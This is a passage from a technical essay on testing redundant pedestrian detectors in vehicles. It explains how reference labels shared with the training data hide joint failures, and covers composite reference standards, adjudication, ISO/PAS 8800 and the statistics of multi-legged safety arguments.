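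In medicine, the equivalent of the outside view is a physical examination or the later course of the disease. The FDA accepts standards that combine several methods, including clinical follow-up. Its example for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, combines bacterial culture, microscopic examination of tissue, and a chemical test for an enzyme the bacterium produces. Retinal photographs show why such methods are needed. Krause and colleagues judged swelling at the centre of the retina by the fatty deposits visible in the photographs, although a proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic images or a depth scan. Adjudication cannot recover depth that the photographs did not record.

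Outside evidence can sometimes be obtained by asking the source of an image. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", which looked right to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

### Composite reference standards

Since every reference has gaps, statisticians sometimes combine several into what Alonzo and Pepe call a composite reference standard. In its simplest form, a patient counts as infected if either of two reference tests is positive. The investigators fix the rule in advance and leave out the test under evaluation, whereas in discrepant analysis the new test's result determines who gets retested.

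In their chlamydia data, the new test detected 87.0% of the infections that culture had found but only 4 of the 6 that culture had missed, so its sensitivity against the composite was lower, at 82.8%. The composite figure is always a weighted average of two such rates, and it falls below the original estimate whenever the new test detects a smaller share of the additional infections than of those already known. This is expected if the old reference and the new test tend to miss the same patients.

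When a company evaluates a pair of redundant channels, such as a camera detector and a lidar detector, the composite reference must leave out both. If each detector were used as part of the reference for the other, a person missed by the annotators and every other source would enter the reference only if one of the two detectors had found them. The detectors could therefore add people to the reference but could not reveal any more joint failures, in which both miss the same person.

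The "either one" rule leaves fewer people out of the reference, but it keeps the nonexistent people from both sets of labels. Suppose the company labels the 100,000 cases again from drone video. The drone reference includes 180 of the 200 half-hidden people but omits 200 people who are in plain view of the car. Scored against the drone reference alone, the pair would show about 386 joint failures: the 10 already known, the 180 newly found, and 196 false ones where both detectors correctly output "person". Under the "either one" rule, the old labels supply the people the drone reference omitted, so the count is 190.

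If we add the 900,000 empty scenes from the earlier example, and the drone software reports a person who isn't there in one of every thousand, the count of joint failures rises by 900 false ones to 1,090. Alonzo and Pepe could use the rule for chlamydia because both reference tests hardly ever flag a healthy patient. If a reference falsely reports people more often than the pair misses real ones, someone has to check its reports.

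### Settling conflicts between two references

In this example, the old and new references conflict in 1,280 cases out of a million. Of these, 180 are people who appear only in the drone reference, 200 are people who appear only in the old labels, and 900 are recorded people who do not exist. Reviewing these cases is a modest amount of work. If the reviewers decide every case correctly, the recorded number of joint failures is 190.

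Each of the 180 real finds becomes a joint failure only if the reviewers rule against the old label. Reviewers who know which answer came from the company's own guideline have a ready reason to uphold it. If they do so in 30% of the 180 cases, the count of joint failures drops to 136. Showing them the detectors' reports would be worse. They would see the old label, the camera detector and the lidar detector all reporting "nobody" and only the new reference disagreeing, although the first three answers have a common source. Going by the earlier experiments with suggested labels, many people would probably go along with the apparent majority.

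The reviewers should therefore see the two answers in random order, without knowing where either came from, along with the best available evidence, such as later frames and the video from above. They should judge whether a person was there and be allowed to answer "cannot tell." They should not have helped make either reference. The company should select the conflicts by comparing the references, not by looking for cases that count against the detectors. If engineers challenge only the labels that make their product fail, corrections can only lower the failure count. Mixing in some cases with known answers, as in the audit of agreed cases, keeps reviewers from inferring that every case is disputed.

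Adjudicators review only the cases where the two references disagree, so the 20 half-hidden people whom the drone also missed stay labeled "nobody" in both. How much a new reference improves the count depends on how many of the 200 it catches, regardless of its overall accuracy.

| Share of the 200 that the new reference catches | Joint failures recorded | Joint failures still hidden |
|---|---|---|
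| None (same guideline) | 10 | 200 |
| 50% | 110 | 100 |
| 90% | 190 | 20 |
| 99.95% | 210 | 0.1 |

A count of 190 joint failures is close to the true 210, and a company that saw it would certainly not accept the pair. But suppose the developers fix every recorded failure and both detectors still miss the 20 people missing from the record. The test would then show no joint failures, while the true rate would be 20 in 100,000, twice the 0.01% acceptance limit used earlier. To support a claim of one joint failure in a million, the reference would have to catch 99.95% of the people whom the guideline leaves out.

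The company needs to measure the catch rate, and it can do this with a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many of the next catch carry a mark. If a drone reference and a separate blind annotation each find 180 half-hidden people, and 162 appear in both, the estimated total is 180 × 180 / 162 = 200. This works only if the two references miss people independently. If 10 of the 200 stood under a tree next to a parked lorry, where neither method could detect them, the estimate would be about 190, so it is best read as a minimum.

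### New errors and broken comparisons

A new reference also contains mistakes, and may be less accurate than the old one. The drone reference in the example is wrong in 1,120 cases out of a million, over five times as often as the old labels. But its mistakes are unrelated to the detectors', so they produce false failures, which the test records and which reviewers can then correct. The old labels had only 200 mistakes, but all of them were in cases where both detectors fail. When counting joint failures, a company should prefer a reference with many unrelated errors to one with few shared errors, if it has the resources to review the false failures.

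The complaint is stronger when nobody can resolve the conflicts. For example, two annotators may never agree whether a dark shape behind a van is a person. The company can then report the count twice, once with all the doubtful cases as people and once with none. If the pair passes both ways, the doubt doesn't affect the result, but if it passes only when none are counted as people, the test is inconclusive.

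The other objection is that a new reference makes earlier results hard to compare. Singh and colleagues corrected COCO instead of replacing it because so much earlier research relies on it. Volkov and colleagues warn that accuracy on their labels is not comparable with a decade of published ImageNet scores. To restore a strict test with one right answer per image, they cropped 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. Every model they tried scored roughly 10 to 14 points lower on these regions than on full images, so these scores are not comparable with the old ones either.

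A company is in a better position than a research field because it has all its old detectors and recordings. It can run the previous pair and the new pair on the same cases and score both pairs against the old and new references, as the ImageNet and COCO researchers did with published models. This requires only extra computing time. If the old pair had 10 recorded joint failures under the old labels and has 190 under the new reference, the company can still compare the two pairs, and it has learned that the figure of 10 was never a safety result.

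The separation between training labels and reference does not last by itself. Once the company sees the 180 people, it will want its training labels to follow the new guideline, and it should, so that the detectors learn to find them. Penquitt and colleagues' relabelling of KITTI showed that detectors quickly pick up the convention their training labels follow. Both channels and the acceptance test will then share the new guideline and its gaps, which further testing under it will not reveal. The company will need another reference that does not depend on that guideline. Measurements from outside the car are the best candidate because no detector trains on them, at least until someone uses the drone data to make training labels.

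## What safety standards ask for and how much the evidence can claim

Separately produced labels are expensive, and a company is more likely to pay for them if a safety standard requires them. The main specification for machine learning in cars requires developers to keep test data apart from training data. The company in the running example could follow that rule and still score both detectors against labels that omit the woman between the vans. To protect her, a standard would also have to require acceptance labels made under different rules from those the detectors learned.

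### ISO/PAS 8800 and labelling rules

The most specific document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Developers use it with ISO 26262, the general standard for functional safety in cars, which still covers random hardware faults and conventional design faults.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that ISO/PAS 8800 uses to judge a data set, including accuracy, completeness, correctness and independence. It describes independence as preventing information from leaking between data sets through their sources or collection methods. Typical violations are splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets and recording both sets on the same streets in the same weather. By this description, two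 sets recorded in different countries are independent even if annotators labelled both using the same guideline.

Accuracy and correctness apply to labels too, but checking a label requires a rule for what counts as correct, and the obvious rule is the labelling guideline. One of the sample requirements in the paper allows labelled pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden. In the accompanying tests, a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails. If annotators drew a box around a woman with only her head and one shoulder showing, the data set would fail the check. ISO/PAS 8800 defines verification as confirming that specified requirements are met, so once a visibility limit is among the requirements, verification confirms that annotators obeyed it.

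Another sample requirement calls for at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. The test compares the number of annotated images with the total, so it can detect 1,500 images without labels but not a person left unlabelled in an image that has other labels. Abbaspour and colleagues also mark KITTI as explicitly addressing correctness, although Penquitt and colleagues found that its original labels omit 41.5% of the visible objects.

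ISO/PAS 8800 does give analysts a way to find the problem, because it requires safety analyses of possible insufficiencies in the data. One method that Abbaspour and colleagues recommend is the hazard and operability study, in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process. Applying "no" to the labelling guideline produces "no box for a person who is present", which directs analysts to the visibility limit. This works only if the analysts accept that the guideline can be wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the method relies on expert judgement.

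In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the specification to a camera-based road-sign detector. He lists the specification's requirements for data and testing, although his example does not address all of them. None of the requirements he lists concerns the labelling rules of the test set.

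His example is more careful than the company's process. People outside the development team create the verification set. Annotators have to draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part, and someone checks a random sample of the boxes. However, the conditions the detector must handle include signs that are unobscured, 10% obscured or 50% obscured. Hawkins calls the list simplified, but a team working from it would have no reason to test a sign that is three-quarters obscured. The vehicle has several parallel information channels, but the example covers only the camera component, not whether the channels share labels.

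### Other standards and guidance

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI in safety functions across industries. It is a technical report, which according to the certification company Nemko offers guidance without mandatory requirements, so it does not require companies to do anything about their labels. A successor with the same title, TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which gives application examples, was still a committee draft when a comment period on it closed in April 2026.

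Bloomfield and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation between channel failures from experimental data where possible. This is good advice, but an experiment scored against the company's labels would give an estimate of zero for the correlation between the company's two detectors.

Medical regulators come closer to requiring independent labels. Under the FDA's rule, the test under evaluation must not influence the reference. If applied to detectors, this rule would exclude labels drafted by either channel, but it would not clearly exclude a guideline shared by the channels and the reference.

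Other projects follow UL 4600 for autonomous products, the AMLAS method for machine-learning components, or guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. An assessor can ask the same question about labelling rules under each of these.

### Arguments with more than one leg

Engineers often support one safety claim with two lines of evidence, called legs, so that one can make up for a weakness in the other. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had one leg based on the quality of the development process and another based on evaluating the finished system.

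Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, analyse how much a second leg adds. Each leg consists of evidence and the assumptions needed to interpret it. Let α be the doubt that remains when the evidence is favourable and the assumptions are true, and let p be the probability that the assumptions are false. If the claim is taken to be false whenever the assumptions are, then

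doubt in the claim ≤ α(1 − p) + p.

Suppose the company tests its pair of detectors on 30,000 cases without a joint failure, which leaves 5% doubt that the joint failure rate is below 0.01%. Its engineers also think there is a 5% chance that the labels hide joint failures. The total doubt about the claim is then up to 9.8%. Another 30,000 cases without a joint failure lower it to 5.2%, but more testing against the same labels cannot bring it below 5%.

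A second leg can lower this floor. If two valid legs together are no more convincing than one, which is a cautious assumption, the formula becomes

doubt in the claim ≤ α(1 − r) + r,

where r is the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood give figures for legs that each have 10% doubt from the evidence and a 10% chance of false assumptions.

| Legs | Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
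|---|---|---|
| One | – | 81% |
| Two | 10% | 81% |
| Two | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two | 0 | 90% |

The second leg adds nothing if the assumptions of both legs always fail together, as happens when the company uses the same labels for both. For example, one leg might test the detectors together, while the other multiplies their separate miss rates, which is justified by the measured correlation of zero. Different analysts could prepare the two legs from different recordings, but both legs would still assume that the labels are right where the detectors fail.

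Changing the method does not always help either. A leg based on comparing the two detectors needs no labels, but it also fails on the half-hidden people. Staged encounters with people who carry satellite receivers are a better second leg, because the weaknesses of such tests, such as unrealistic scenes, are unlikely to have the same cause as those of the first leg.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent. An assessor who finds one to be false has reason to think the engineers do not understand the system well, and so to doubt the other assumptions. They also cite a study of physicists, whose estimates of constants such as the speed of light were overconfident for more than a century despite repeated measurements by different laboratories.

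Testing the channels separately adds little to an assessment of the pair, even when the labels are correct. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that nobody had found a simple upper limit on the correlation between two channels, so testers have to assess the pair as a whole. They then ask whether records of single-channel failures can make that assessment more precise. In their example, testers know that one channel fails on 0.1% of demands and the other on 0.05%. The testers start by treating every joint failure rate from zero to 0.05% as equally likely, then observe 10,000 demands without a joint failure.

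An assessor who ignores the separate channels' results can be 95% sure that the joint failure rate is below 0.029%. If the assessor also counts the channels' ten and five separate failures, the limit drops to 0.018%. If neither channel had failed, the limit would rise to 0.0485%, almost the maximum. With known failure rates, at least one channel would fail on about fifteen demands in 10,000 if the channels' failures never overlapped, and on about ten if they overlapped completely. A run with no failures is therefore evidence of overlap.

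### What a shared test oracle does to the argument

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a detector, it is the set of reference labels. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, build a probability model of an argument with two legs: a test judged by an oracle that may be wrong, and a mathematical verification that the program meets its specification. They expect doubts about the oracle and the specification to be linked, since people who misunderstood what the program should do could get both wrong.

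They assume, pessimistically, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. A label set that hides joint failures is a partial version of this, because it hides some failures and reports others. If the assumption holds, a perfect test result makes it more likely that the oracle is wrong. Suppose the engineers put the chance of bad labels at 5%, and a pair as good as theirs would pass an honest test 37% of the time. A pair scored against bad labels always passes. After a pass, the probability that the labels are bad is

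0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.37) = 12%.

Littlewood and Wright find that a second leg can cut the doubt in a claim to a third in a reasonably plausible example, but that a fully successful second leg can sometimes lower confidence in the claim. An invented example that follows their assumptions shows how this can happen. An assessor thinks a program has a 10% chance of being perfect, an 80% chance of having faults that rarely matter, and a 10% chance of being unsafe. There is also a 10% chance that the specification is wrong, in which case the oracle is wrong too.

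The test rejects unsafe programs and passes the others if its oracle is correct, and the verification passes only perfect programs if its specification is correct. If the specification and oracle are both wrong, every program passes both the test and the verification.

| Evidence | Probability that the specification and oracle are wrong | Probability that the program is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
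| Passes the test | 11% | 1.1% |
| Passes the test and the verification | 53% | 5.3% |

Perfect programs are rare, so a successful verification is slightly more likely to come from a wrong specification than from a perfect program. The assessor then has to discount the test too, because a wrong specification would make its oracle wrong. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. For detectors, this possibility is a reason to be suspicious of near-perfect agreement with the labels on scenes that everyone expected to be hard.

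Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) offers a more systematic way to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument. Someone still has to estimate how likely the labels are to be right, and an audit can supply evidence for that estimate.

### The limit on the claim

Leaving the false joint failures out of the earlier formula for a pair can only make the result more pessimistic, so

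true joint failure rate ≤ measured rate + hidden rate.

Testers therefore need an upper limit for each of the two parts. A test with 30,000 cases and no recorded joint failure limits the measured part to 0.01%. An audit of 1,470 agreed cases that finds no errors limits the hidden part to about 0.2%. The sum is 0.21%, 21 times the 0.01% the company wanted to claim.

| Test cases without a recorded joint failure | Audited cases without a hidden failure | Limit on the measured part | Limit on the hidden part | Limit for the pair |
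|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | unknown | unknown |
| 30,000 | 1,470 | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,470 | 0.0003% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The extra 970,000 test cases in the third row improve the claim by a hundredth of a percentage point. When there are no joint failures in the test, the 1,470 audited cases alone would support almost the same claim, as a small test with checked labels. The remaining cases mainly show how well the detectors reproduce the labels.

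Each limit in the table has 95% confidence, so both hold at once with at least 90% confidence. To have 95% confidence in the sum, the company would need to calculate each limit at 97.5%, which raises the limit for the pair in the second row to 0.26%.

The reviewers' mistakes raise the limit further. If they notice only 80% of the people the labels omit, the hidden part rises from 0.20% to 0.25%. The audit gives no limit for people who do not appear in the recordings, such as someone completely hidden behind a van.

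A separately produced reference can reduce the share of cases with hidden errors across the entire test set. If the old guideline leaves out people in at most 0.2% of cases, and the new reference catches at least 90% of those cases, these omissions can remain hidden in at most 0.02% of cases. The company needs evidence for both figures and an audit for other errors that the detectors and the new reference might share.

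An audit would need more than 30,000 cases to support a limit of 0.01% for the pair, so it is simpler to relabel an entire acceptance set of 30,000 cases under an independent process and count joint failures directly.

### Wording the claim

After its test, the company might write that "both detectors miss a pedestrian in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters". The test supports only a statement about agreement with the labels. With the audit, the company could write something like this:

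> We selected 30,000 encounters at random from drives in the listed towns and seasons. We found no encounter in which both detectors missed a person labelled under our guideline, which leaves out people less than half visible. Reviewers who saw neither the labels nor the detectors' outputs checked a random sample of 1,470 encounters on which the detectors and the label agreed, and found nobody whom both detectors had missed. They noticed 95% of the people in scenes with known answers. We have at least 90% confidence that both detectors miss a person visible in the recordings in fewer than 0.23% of encounters.

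The figure is 0.23% instead of 0.21% because the reviewers overlook one person in twenty. The statement is long, but each sentence limits the claim in a way that a reader could otherwise miss. Anyone who later wants to use the detectors in another country, or on roads with many parked vans, can see which parts of the evidence no longer apply.

If 0.23% is too high, the company can make a narrower claim that covers only people who are at least half visible. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the people responsible for the larger system when an AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of the range of inputs, as it would here. Those engineers could then make the car drive more slowly beside parked vehicles, so it can stop for someone the detectors find late.

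The narrower claim still needs an audit, because the detectors and the labels may share sources of error other than the visibility rule. If the reviewers check only 1,470 cases, they cannot support a rate below about 0.2% for this claim either.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who reads only the test report will see a low joint failure rate, a correlation near zero and perhaps a note that experts reviewed the disputed labels. All of these can be true in the running example, but the following records are more useful.

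- **The labelling guidelines for development and for acceptance.** If they are the same document, the assessor should ask how many people in the recordings fall under each exclusion. A company that has never counted them cannot limit the hidden part.
- **The cases that the scoring program discards, with the reason for each.** The final score does not show them.
- **Results for both detectors on the same cases, one row per case.** The assessor cannot check a summary of the joint rate without the rows.
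- **The origin of each reference label.** The assessor needs to know which sensor data the annotators saw, whether a model drafted the labels, and what that model had trained on.
- **The audit instructions and all the results.** Reviewers who judged whether each label followed the guideline have not tested the guideline. The results should include the known people whom they overlooked.
- **Every label that changed after the first test run.** It is a warning sign if nearly all the changes turned recorded failures into successes.
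- **The log of access to the acceptance set.** It should have no entries from before the company froze the detectors.
- **The assumptions behind each leg of the argument.** For each pair of legs, the company should name the most likely event that would make both sets of assumptions false.

The assessor can also review a sample of recordings without the labels. Reviewing 300 agreed cases at a minute each takes about five hours and, in the running example, gives a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 200 people whom the labels and both detectors miss.
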